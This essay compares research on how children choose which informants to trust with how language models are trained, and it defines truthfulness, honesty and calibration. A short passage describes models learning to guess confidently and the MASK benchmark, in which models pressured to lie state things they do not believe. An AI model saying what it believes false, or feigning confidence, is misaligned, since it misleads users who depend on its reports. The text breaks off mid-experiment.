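# What children's selective trust in informants suggests about training truthful language models

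## What is selective trust, and what would make a language model truthful?

A child sees an object that she has never seen before. One adult calls it a "toma", another calls it a "mido", and the child has to pick one. Nothing about the object's shape or colour reveals its name, so she can rely only on what she knows about the two adults. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026), in *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, recount this case from a 2004 experiment by Koenig and colleagues. The children had already watched one adult name familiar things correctly and the other name them wrongly, and they took the new word from the adult who had been right. The original article, *Trust in Testimony*, reports this preference in three- and four-year-olds who could say which adult was reliable.

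Testimony is any spoken or written claim that a learner receives from someone else instead of observing the fact directly. The informant is the person, document or system that makes the claim. Children need testimony for much more than names. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* gives as examples the age of the universe (13.8 billion years) and the fact that chlorophyll makes plants green, neither of which a five-year-old can confirm. Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children’s Selective Learning from Others*, point out that the problem of judging testimony is especially pressing in childhood, when much is new and a child can check little of it.

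One way to cope is default trust, which means accepting a claim when there is no reason to doubt it. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter hid a sticker and then either told three-year-olds a wrong location or placed an arrow on the wrong location. Every child searched in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the opposite place, while those who heard the spoken claim kept believing it. Selective trust, as in the "toma" case, means believing or consulting some informants more than others because of what one knows about them. The same child can have both habits, perhaps because preferring one of two speakers is easier than disbelieving the only speaker.

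Philosophers debated whether trust needs reasons long before anyone ran experiments on it. In *Of Miracles*, David Hume held that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown us that facts usually match their reports. Thomas Reid, in a 1764 argument included in *The Philosophy of Reid*, held that we are naturally disposed to believe others. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would grow with experience, so infants would believe nobody and could never learn from anyone, and the most experienced adults would be the most credulous. Instead, he wrote, credulity is "unlimited in children" until they meet with deceit, and experience then reduces it. Hume's successors are now called reductionists and Reid's anti-reductionists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes their disagreement as being over whether testimony is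 a source of knowledge in its own right or derives its authority from perception, memory and inference.

Hume and Reid held similar views on how a sensible adult weighs a report. Hume grew suspicious when witnesses contradicted each other, were few, had a stake in the matter, or spoke too hesitantly or too vehemently. Reid granted that several disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded carry far more weight than one.

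### Vigilance

More recently, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, dispute the idea that people trust by default and doubt only on special occasions. They claim that humans have mental mechanisms for handling the risk of being misinformed, and that these run constantly alongside comprehension, mostly at a low level. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we stroll among strangers without fear but still track where everyone is heading, and pay closer attention when somebody lurches. They question how people could notice a reason for doubt if they weren't already watching for one.

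The evidence against Sperber and colleagues came mainly from experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. When a distraction interfered with the signal, people later tended to remember false sentences as true, as though belief were automatic and disbelief took extra work. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Later experiments used statements whose falsehood would matter to a reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a good reply to Gilbert, but it explains the sticker experiment less well, because the three-year-olds surely cared where the sticker was.

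*Epistemic Vigilance* distinguishes judging a speaker from judging what the speaker says, which is its most useful idea for the comparison with machines. Judging the speaker means asking whether she is competent (has the information) and benevolent (means to share it). Judging the content means checking the claim against what one already knows, whoever made it. Even infants do some of this. Nurmsoo and colleagues describe a study in which 18-month-olds stood at the top of a slope while their mothers, at the bottom, either encouraged them to come down or warned them not to. The infants ignored encouragement on slopes that were plainly too steep and warnings on slopes that were plainly easy. They followed their mothers' advice only when they could not tell for themselves whether a slope was safe.

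### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually does. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimizing this penalty is the same as making the training text as probable as possible. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

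Nothing in that procedure checks whether a statement is true. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" appear a hundred times in a collection, in settings the model cannot tell apart, followed by "Canberra" seventy times and "Sydney" thirty times. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that gives it 0.99, much closer to what a geographer would say, has an average penalty of about 1.39, so training pushes the second model towards the first. If the settings do differ, perhaps because atlases are right and holiday blogs are wrong, the model can lower its penalty further by learning which kind of document makes which claim. But pretraining rewards the model for using that knowledge to reproduce each document faithfully, including its mistakes.

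Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small language models. The training text contained each of several thousand mathematics problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between the right solution and all the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the right solution 59% of the probability, while smaller models trained on the same text showed no preference for it. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave the right solution only between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the false solutions being slightly shorter. In a related test with four false solutions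 to every correct one, again from a consistent rule, the model favoured the false one in 90% of comparisons.

These models are tiny by current standards, Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones, and the truth did gain some advantage over one false rule that was constructed differently. Still, the results clearly show that scattered errors partly cancel out, while a consistent error mostly does not, however wrong it is.

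Pretrained models learn a great many truths because people mostly write what they believe. Human vigilance may be part of the reason. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian that speakers are honest largely because their hearers would catch dishonesty. If that is right, a model trained on text written for wary readers benefits from their vigilance without having had to be vigilant itself.

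Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually follow pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers that are scored, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. A common version of reinforcement learning, which *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses in simplified form, raises the estimated reward while keeping the model close to its pretrained state. This later training therefore largely selects among continuations that pretraining already made likely.

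Training on a score can make a model more truthful if the score tracks truth. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback improved truthfulness on several tests, but also warns that reward models are imperfect stand-ins for truth. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and the reward model learns that preference. Grading schemes can also favor confident answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream tests of language models reward guessing, and that simple changes to the scoring would remove the incentive.

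### Truthful, honest, calibrated

Researchers use "honesty" loosely. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects several competing definitions, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) treats both factual accuracy and well-judged confidence as aspects of honesty. It is better to separate three properties, because a method can improve one without changing the others.

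A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia has said something truthful, however it produced the answer internally.

A model is honest when what it says matches what it internally represents as true, including how sure it is. If training has led a model to represent Sydney as Australia's capital and it answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If the same model answers "Canberra" because the user seems to want that answer, it is truthful but dishonest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes the same distinction and notes that the usual tests of truthfulness, which only check answers against the facts, cannot separate a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it and says something else.

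Separating honesty from accuracy takes more than one question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gets a statement from a model with a prompt that pressures it to lie, and uses separate prompts to find out what the model believes. It scores honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so that claims made at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model answers a hundred geography questions, says each time that it is 95% sure, and gets eighty right. It is overconfident, but nobody could discover this from a single answer, such as a correct one about Canberra. The model is also dishonest if it internally represents its chances of being right as 80% but says 95%. If it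 internally represents them as 95%, it is faithfully reporting a bad estimate.

Good calibration does not guarantee the other two properties. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes a hypothetical system that assigns 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated because nine of the ten are true, but it has still expressed high confidence in a clear falsehood, which may have been chosen because it was useful to somebody.

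### What would count as a counterpart

Three kinds of information can help a child or a model decide what to believe. The first is track record, an informant's history of right and wrong claims that the learner could check. The second is agreement, when several informants make the same claim, which is most useful when each has independent evidence. The third is first-hand checking, which for a child means looking, touching or trying something out. A model might do this by running a program.

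Comparing a language model with a child on each of these is worthwhile only if the model uses the same information as the child, and to the same effect. Looser resemblances are easy to find. The model need not feel anything like trust, or even reason about other minds. Nurmsoo and colleagues point out that a child who avoids an inaccurate speaker might be treating her much as an adult treats a clock that keeps bad time, without thinking about why it goes wrong. A model that treated an inaccurate website the same way would have a real counterpart to that part of the child's behaviour, even if it differed from a child in many other ways.

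Giving less weight to a badly spelled forum post than to an encyclopedia article resembles selective trust, but a model that does this may be responding only to the spelling. A better test would give the model two sources written in the same style, one right and the other wrong on matters it can check, and see which it relies on for a new question. A test of how the model treats agreement would vary where the claims come from. Three reports based on separate measurements should move the model more than three copies of one press release. If the model can check a document's claim by running a program, the output should be able to overturn that claim, and ideally the model would then rely less on the document's other claims as well.

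## How do children decide which informant to believe?

Most later research on selective trust was modeled on the "toma" experiment. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a review of 45 studies published between 2008 and 2018, found that 28 of them used a version of it. In the original experiment, reported in *Trust in Testimony*, one adult was consistently right about the familiar objects and the other was consistently wrong.

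Few people are always right or always wrong. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) therefore varied how often each speaker made mistakes. In their films, a man puts four familiar objects, one at a time, on a table between two women in different coloured shirts and asks each woman to name them. After each object, the experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child for the right one, which shows whether the child knows the word. The experimenter then asks which woman was not very good at answering.

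The child then sees four objects that children are unlikely to know, such as a squeegee and a toilet flapper. Before the women speak, the child says which of them to ask. After both have spoken, the child says which name seems right. The experiment therefore measures both whom children consult and whom they believe.

The first experiment had 41 children and the second had 57, all about three or four years old. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

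| How often the two women were right | Age 3, asked her | Age 3, believed her | Age 4, asked her | Age 4, believed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 70 | 67 | 84 | 88 |
| 100% and 25% | 65 | 68 | 79 | 80 |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 61 | 50 | 85 | 80 |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 58 | 55 | 72 | 69 |
| 75% and 25% | 49 | 51 | 53 | 62 |

The three-year-olds reliably favoured the better speaker only when she had made no mistakes. They trusted a woman who was right three times out of four no more than one who was wrong every time. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that children of this age start out trusting everybody and stop trusting anyone who makes an error. Some of the children objected when asked which woman was worse, because they thought neither was any good.

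One result doesn't fit this account. When one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the three-year-olds scored 68%, better than chance, on the questions about who was good at answering. But they then ignored the difference when choosing whom to ask and whom to believe. Pasquini and colleagues say they cannot explain this. Some three-year-olds may be able to see that one speaker is better than another before they can use that knowledge.

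The four-year-olds favoured the more accurate speaker in every condition, except when choosing whom to ask in the hardest one, so they were doing more than looking for a perfect record. But because each woman had named exactly four objects, the experiments could not show whether the children were counting a speaker's errors or estimating what share of her claims were wrong. The difference matters in ordinary life because a parent makes far more mistakes in a year than a stranger makes in five minutes, and a child who only counted errors would trust the stranger over the parent.

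### Keeping a running score

*Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy* (Ronfard and Lane, 2016) used a single informant to separate counts from proportions. 120 children aged four to seven watched videos in which a woman called Tracy looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The children picked a cup and then saw what was in both. Tracy was wrong in one of the four rounds, either the first, second or third.

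Immediately after Tracy's mistake, children trusted her least if it was her only claim so far, more if she had been right in one of two rounds, and most if she had been right in two of three. Every child had seen her make exactly one error, so a child who only counted errors would have trusted her equally in all three cases. By this age, children seem to take a speaker's correct claims into account as well as her errors.

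In Ronfard and Lane's study, the children mostly followed Tracy in the first round, when they knew nothing about her accuracy. If her first claim was wrong, they chose the cup she had not named more often than chance in the next round. They also regained trust in her quickly. By the last round, she had been right in two of three attempts for every child, and the timing of her error had no robust effect on whether they followed her. Half of the children heard Tracy apologize for her mistake. The apology made them more likely to say that it was an accident, but not more likely to follow her next claim.

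In another experiment, reported in *Exploring Information Use in Children's Decision Making* (2023), children had to judge a colour from base rates (how common each colour was), from a witness's report, or from both. They relied on the witness about as often as the witness had been right before. When the two conflicted, most of the children sided with an accurate witness and neglected the base rates. With an inaccurate witness, they chose the more common colour more often.

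A child may also have heard about an informant's character before meeting her. In *Updating trust*, Bhatti, Lane and Ronfard (2024) told children aged four to eight that an informant was honest or dishonest, then had them play eleven rounds of the sticker game with her. The team's online description of the design, *Updating Trust (Study 1)* (2022), also includes a group who heard nothing about her. In the first study, with 201 children, the informant was wrong in the first five rounds and right in the last six. In the second, with 144 children, she was again right in 55% of rounds, but in a less predictable order.

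What the children had heard about the informant's honesty strongly affected their trust in the earliest rounds, when they had little else to go on. When her behaviour was too erratic to predict, only children of about seven and older went back to using her reputation. Using it is sensible in both cases, since a reputation is most useful when experience is lacking or unclear.

### Accuracy against familiarity and looks

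These experiments are small, so the size of the accuracy effect is better estimated across many of them. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, conducted three meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier results) covering 51 studies and 88 experiments with children aged three to six. Children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to endorse what that informant said.

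An earlier review by Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, gives median effects for studies of past accuracy as Cohen's *d*, which is the size of a preference divided by how much children differ from each other. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Among three-year-olds, the median was 0.60 for whom they asked and 0.61 for whom they believed. Among four-year-olds, it was 0.80 and 0.96. In Pasquini's first experiment, three-year-olds believed the speaker who was always right over the one who was always wrong 67% of the time, an effect of about 0.6. Three-year-olds with a real preference of this size will still often choose the wrong speaker.

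Sometimes the less accurate informant is nicer or more familiar. In these cases, Tong, Wang and Danovitch found that three-year-olds did not favour the more knowledgeable informant, while children aged four to six consistently did. In the 2019 review, however, young children in such cases showed roughly no preference for the accurate informant, with median effects of −0.03 for asking and −0.17 for believing.

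Individual studies suggest that how children weigh accuracy against an informant's other traits depends on the trait. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) gave 61 children aged three to five conflicting information from a familiar and an unfamiliar teacher. All three age groups initially trusted the familiar teacher more. According to *The roots of critical thinking*, a review by Brosseau-Liard (2018), the three-year-olds still preferred the familiar teacher despite that teacher's recent errors. The review also describes four-year-olds who accepted claims about products from familiar cartoon characters and did not reliably stop when the characters proved less accurate. In another experiment it describes, researchers put children into arbitrary groups. This disrupted the children's usual preference for the accurate speaker when the inaccurate one belonged to their own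 group.

Good looks can also sway children. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers* reports an experiment with 132 four- and five-year-olds in which children preferred the more attractive of two informants even when that informant had made more mistakes. This seems to conflict with the finding that children give the most weight to an informant's knowledge from the age of four.

Children have better reason to keep trusting a familiar teacher who misnames objects in an experiment than an attractive stranger who does the same. A child has heard thousands of claims from her teacher, most of them right, so a few wrong names change that record very little. She has no such record for the stranger. An experimenter who knows only about the wrong names may mistake the child's use of more evidence for bias.

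An informant's accuracy can outweigh some of children's social preferences. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment by Jaswal and Neely in which children at first trusted adults over other children, but trusted a child over an adult once they had seen the child name things correctly and the adult name them wrongly.

### What a record covers

An informant's track record is useful only if it helps predict whether their next claim is true, and someone who knows what an object is called may not know how it works. Children do generalize from one kind of knowledge to another. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) cite an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched one person name objects reliably and another name them unreliably, then preferred the reliable namer's demonstration of what new objects were for. Ronfard and Lane cite another in which three-year-olds extended the same preference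 to the rules of a game.

But children generalize less when they have evidence about each kind of knowledge separately. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers* describes an experiment by Kushnir, Vredenburgh and Schneider with two informants. One knew what new toys were called but not how they worked, and the other could work them but didn't know their names. Children preferred the first informant for names and the second for operating toys. Brosseau-Liard reports that four-year-olds can track accuracy in different domains at once, and prefer the person who has been right in the domain they are asking about.

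Children aged three to five have a rough idea of what doctors and car mechanics know about, according to Brosseau-Liard, but they struggle to judge what an unfamiliar specialist such as an "eagle expert" would know. They take several more years to understand that being good at science doesn't make someone an authority on morality.

It is harder to say whether children generalize more broadly from a speaker's incompetence than from her expertise. When they prefer advice about tools from someone who has named objects reliably over advice from someone who hasn't, they could be trusting the first speaker more or distrusting the second on every subject. We can't tell which from an experiment that compares only those two people. *When Helping Hurts* cites work by Koenig and Jaswal in connection with the wider question of whether children judge people globally or domain by domain. The answer matters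 because a child who distrusts a person on every subject after one display of ignorance will avoid some errors but also miss a good deal of true information.

Some errors are also worse than others. Calling a tiger a lion is a smaller mistake than calling it a clock. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies with 374 children aged four to seven, who chose between informants whose errors differed in size. Four-year-olds picked the more accurate informant only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. This rose to 62% at five, 77% at six and 88% at seven.

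Acting on that judgment was harder. The seven-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate informant 80% of the time but accepted her answer only 59% of the time. Children who know which informant is more accurate may still choose an answer for another reason, perhaps because it sounds right to them.

How an informant came to be right can also affect children's opinion of her. *When Helping Hurts* found that children judged groups that received help to be less smart than groups that did not. Einav and Robinson reported in 2011 that four-year-olds distinguish knowledgeable informants from those who are merely accurate, such as someone who needed help with her answers. Making this distinction takes more than counting an informant's correct answers, although how much understanding it requires is disputed.

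Children also prefer informants who give them information. In an experiment in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, some speakers made informative statements that the children couldn't check, while others uttered tautologies, which are always true but convey no information. When the children later needed names for new objects, they preferred the informative speakers, although those speakers had never been shown to be right and the others had said only true things. By age five, this preference appeared on every measure.

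### One informant and no rival

In the experiments with two speakers, a child who distrusts one can believe the other. But Ronfard and Lane, citing work by Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu among others, point out that in everyday life a child usually hears from one person at a time, often someone she has met many times.

Young children are much more trusting when there is only one informant. Ronfard and Lane summarize several experiments, including those of Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, in which three- and four-year-olds tended to follow an informant who had just been wrong several times in a row. In the sticker experiment described earlier, three-year-olds still believed the spoken claims after eight had been wrong. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes a similar experiment by Couillard and Woodward, in which an adult misled three-year-olds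 about a hidden sticker ten times. The children kept searching the wrong place for longer when she pointed at it than when she put a marker on it.

In Pasquini's experiments, three-year-olds stopped preferring a speaker after she made one error, yet here they were gullible. This is odd unless choosing between two speakers is easier than disbelieving the only one. If it is easier, a child's strong preference between two speakers is poor evidence that the child would resist the less reliable speaker when no one else is there.

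Children may be more critical of machines than of people. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, averaging just over four years old, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted or distrusted the voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted the humans, even inaccurate ones. Children's beliefs about an informant's agency (roughly, whether it can think and act for itself) helped explain how much they trusted the voice assistants and the humans, but not the robots.

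The pattern may fade as children get older. Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes a study of three- to five-year-olds in which the younger children were more likely to accept information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted both. Together, these studies suggest that young children can use a lone informant's record, but that something about people in particular makes them less likely to do so. The studies don't suggest that children distrust machines in general, since they readily trusted an accurate robot.

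### Strangers at the school

Believing the wrong name for a squeegee does a child no harm. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* tested whether accuracy matters when the stakes are higher. An unfamiliar adult told each of 240 children aged three to six things that the child knew to be true or knew to be false, then tried to lead the child to another place on the school grounds. Children were less willing to go with a woman if she had been wrong, and this effect grew with age. They were reluctant to go with a man whether he had been right or wrong.

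In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for a kindergarten, with parental consent. An assistant playing with the child left the room to take a phone call. A stranger then came in, gave either the right or the wrong names for the child's parents, and invited the child to fetch a present from a car outside. Each of the two experiments had 60 children, or about 15 for each combination of age and accuracy.

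With a female stranger, 69% of the three- and four-year-olds agreed to leave when she had the names right and 57% when she had them wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the five- and six-year-olds, 47% agreed to leave with the accurate stranger and only one child agreed to leave with the inaccurate one. With a male stranger, the older children again agreed more often when he was accurate, but the numbers were very small (four children against one). The younger children agreed more often when he was inaccurate, eleven against seven, but this difference is probably noise.

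Mou and colleagues conclude that children trusted the woman more than the man, but the evidence is weak. Their percentages imply that about 27 of 60 children left with her and 23 of 60 with him. Also, 18 of the 30 younger children left with the man, which is hard to reconcile with the general reluctance in the earlier field test.

The older children's use of accuracy is the most consistent result, but it isn't clearly a good thing in this setting. Someone who knows a mother's name may be a family friend, but may equally be an abductor who has done some research. Knowing the name shows that the stranger is informed about the family, but it is little evidence that she means well. Teaching about strangers may have protected the children better. In the experiment with the woman, 97% of the children who refused to leave had learned about the danger of going with strangers, compared with about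 half of those who left. But older children may have had more of this teaching, so the comparison can't establish that the teaching caused the refusals.

### What a choice between two speakers measures

A forced choice between two informants is a good test of whether children notice and remember differences in accuracy. The new names are meaningless and the experimenters swap which woman is accurate, so a consistent preference for the accurate one must come from what the children saw her do. The test is much worse at showing what a child believes, because a child who thinks the accurate speaker is probably right will give the same answer as a child who distrusts both speakers but distrusts the accurate one slightly less.

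Children may not believe the answer they choose. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an experimenter's surprising claim and found that it was false, yet many still endorsed it (43% with one kind of experimenter and 29% with another). They may have been polite, or unwilling to contradict an adult. Agreeing with a speaker is partly a social act, so experiments that record only agreement will overestimate how much children believe false claims.

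It is also unclear whether these tasks measure a stable ability. *Savvy or haphazard?* tested 176 children aged three to six on several selective learning tasks and found that a child's performance on one was mostly unrelated to performance on the others. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* cites research in which children as a group sided with the accurate speaker, but individual children's choices shifted with the order of presentation, their mood or a wish to be silly. Group averages are therefore more trustworthy than claims about a particular child. The samples are also narrow. Of the 45 studies in *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, 60% came from the United States, and most of those that described their samples had mainly white, middle-class children.

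A test of a language model could easily have the same main weakness as this method. A model that sees two conflicting documents and agrees with the one from the more accurate source has shown a preference like the four-year-olds'. The test would also need to present the unreliable document alone, because three-year-olds go wrong in that situation and a preference between two sources doesn't help when there is only one.

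## Do children reason about what informants know, or follow simpler cues?

A four-year-old who takes a new word from the more accurate speaker might think this speaker knows a lot of words. She might just like that speaker better, or have stopped listening to the other one. All three would lead to the same choice in the standard experiment, but to different choices in other situations. Some would also be easier to reproduce in a language model, because getting a model to favour some sources is much easier than getting it to work out what a source could have known.

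The cues that children respond to don't establish whether they reason about what informants know. *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026) cites one study in which children preferred an authority over a subordinate, which might be mere deference, and others in which they preferred people with direct access to information over people reporting hearsay.

### Trust as inference

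Sobel and Kushnir (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, propose that children judge testimony by rational inference, using what they already know about the physical and social world. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. In their model, an informant is either knowledgeable or not, and either helpful or not. A knowledgeable informant always believes the right name for an object, while an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant tries to make the child share her belief, and an unhelpful one tries to prevent this. The child hears only the name, and reasons backwards from it with Bayes' rule:

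P(*s*, *k*, *h* | *l*) ∝ P(*l* | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*)

Here *l* is the name the informant gives, *s* is the correct name, *k* is whether she is knowledgeable and *h* is whether she is helpful. An explanation of why she gave that name is more probable if it was plausible beforehand and would have led her to say it. A child who already knows that the object is a ball can therefore learn about the informant from what she calls it, while one who already trusts her can learn the object's name.

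A simpler calculation illustrates this by combining knowledge and helpfulness into reliability, the chance that an informant's next claim is right. Suppose a child starts with a neutral prior, as if she had already heard one right claim and one wrong claim from each informant. An informant who is then right four times out of four has an estimated reliability of 5/6, and one who is wrong all four times has 1/6. If the two then give different names for a new object and exactly one is right, the chance that it is the accurate informant is proportional to 5/6 × 5/6, and the chance that it is the other is proportional to 1/6 × 1/6. The odds are therefore 25 to 1 in favour of the accurate informant.

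A more trusting child might start as if she had already heard eight right claims and two wrong ones from each informant. Her estimates of their reliability then become 12/14 for the accurate informant and 8/14, or 57%, for the inaccurate one. She still favours the accurate informant, by 4.5 to 1, but if she hears only the inaccurate one, she will believe what that informant says. A single trusting prior can therefore lead a child both to prefer the better of two speakers and to believe an inaccurate speaker heard alone.

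The prior has to be stronger than this to explain the sticker experiment, in which three-year-olds still believed a speaker after eight false claims.

| What the child starts with | Accurate informant, after 4 right | Inaccurate informant, after 4 wrong | Odds for the accurate one | Inaccurate informant, after 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 wrong | 83% | 17% | 25 to 1 | 10% |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 86% | 57% | 4.5 to 1 | 44% |
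| 16 right, 4 wrong | 83% | 67% | 2.5 to 1 | 57% |

Only the child in the last row would still believe the speaker after eight errors. If she also chooses between two speakers in proportion to the odds, she will side with the accurate one about 71% of the time, close to the 67% that Pasquini and colleagues found among three-year-olds.

But the same prior does not fit some of Pasquini's other results. It predicts that children will prefer the more accurate speaker at almost the same rate whether the two speakers are right 100% and 25% of the time (67%) or 75% and 0% of the time (66%). The three-year-olds scored 68% in the first case but only 50% to 55% in the second. A single error by the more accurate speaker seems to have reduced their trust in her far more than any calculation of this kind predicts.

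The full model did better with four-year-olds. With one moderately trusting prior (a 0.6 expectation of both knowledge and helpfulness), its predictions correlated at 0.82 with children's choices across four sets of experiments, although Shafto and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand where children had special information, such as long experience of a familiar teacher. They found that neither knowledge nor helpfulness alone explained the results.

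This isn't evidence that children carry out Bayesian inference, and Shafto and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism in the brain. In the simple version, a child could get identical numbers by a much less sophisticated method that requires no concept of knowledge. The child would start with an estimate of 1/2 and, after each claim, move it part of the way towards 1 if the claim was right or towards 0 if it was wrong, first by a third of the gap, then a quarter, then a fifth, then a sixth. Four right claims would take the estimate to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. This is learning from prediction error, the difference between what a learner expected and what happened, which psychologists also use to explain how rats learn that a light means food.

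### Impressions and associations

One simpler possibility is that children form a general impression of a person as good or bad and apply it to everything. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) cites experiments in which three- to five-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a strong person rather than a weak one. Young children also expect nice people to be clever and knowledgeable people to be nice.

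Association is an even simpler explanation. In *Who Knows?*, Heyes (2016) argues that most selective copying, in humans as well as other animals, comes from general-purpose learning that is not specific to other minds. In one experiment that Heyes discusses, frog-eating bats learned to find food at a loudspeaker playing a certain sound, then fed alongside another bat that used a second loudspeaker. Bats came to prefer the second loudspeaker if their own had begun to provide food only half the time, but not if it always provided food. Irregular rewards weaken the association between a sound and food, which would make the first loudspeaker less attractive even to a bat that had no rule of copying others when dissatisfied. Heyes's point is that animals can behave as if they follow such a rule without knowing it.

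Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, makes a similar argument about children who copy actions, and asks researchers to separate what selective learning achieves from how it works. That article leaves out verbal testimony, but other psychologists have used Heyes's work to explain selective trust as a matter of attention. On this explanation, a child comes to pay more attention to a speaker who calls an apple an apple than to one who calls it a house, because the first speaker's word fits what the child sees. The child therefore learns more of the first speaker's new words.

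Attention might not shift in this direction. Heyes also notes that learners generally attend more to an event after a large prediction error, so children might pay more attention to a woman who calls apples houses than to one who names them correctly. Researchers can test this by measuring where children look.

### Telling the accounts apart

Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, reversed the usual order of the experiment. Forty-two five-year-olds first watched two unfamiliar women each use the word "Mido" for a different object. The children then saw one woman name familiar things correctly while the other called a baby a car and an apple a house. When asked which object was the Mido, 69% chose the one the reliable woman had named. This rose to 74% when the objects appeared on paper without the women.

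The children had no reason to pay more attention to either woman when they first heard the word. Even while the women were naming familiar things, the children who later chose the reliable woman's object looked at each woman for about 28 seconds, so a difference in attention doesn't explain their choices.

In the first test, 29 children chose the reliable woman's object, and 16 of them explained their choice by how well she had named things. Of the 13 children who didn't choose her object, only one mentioned this. Children could have invented the reason after choosing, but then it would be odd that the 25 who didn't mention reliability split almost evenly, with 13 choosing the reliable woman's object and 12 not. Nearly all the children could say which woman was better at naming, so knowing this wasn't enough to make them use it.

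These results might only show that children came to like the reliable woman and chose whatever she had pointed at. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, used a test that makes this unlikely. Two speakers, one reliable and one not, called two different toys a "toma". When an experimenter asked 36 five-year-olds for the toma, 26 handed over the reliable speaker's toy. When he asked for the "blicket", a word that neither speaker had used, 25 handed over the other toy. Children who simply liked the reliable speaker's toy would have chosen it both times. These children seem to have accepted that her toy was the toma and inferred that the new word must mean the other one.

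Two-year-olds did not favour the reliable speaker. Of the 32 whom Schmid and colleagues tested, 12 chose the reliable speaker's toy as the toma and 17 chose the unreliable speaker's. Another group heard each speaker use the word twice as often, and still chose at chance. In a third experiment, the speakers taught different words for different toys, so the children did not have to choose between the speakers. Two-year-olds learned the words regardless of the speaker's record, and looked towards the correct toy when they heard either one. Neither age group looked longer at the reliable speaker while she taught the new word, and how long a child looked at her did not predict the child's choice.

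So far, the older children could still have been using a simple rule such as "believe whoever has been right more often". *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* (Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) reports an experiment in which that rule doesn't help. An experimenter hid toy animals under three cups and told each child that one of two puppets had secretly peeked. One puppet said what was under a cup and then lifted it. The other lifted the cup first and then said what was there. Each puppet did this with two cups and was right both times.

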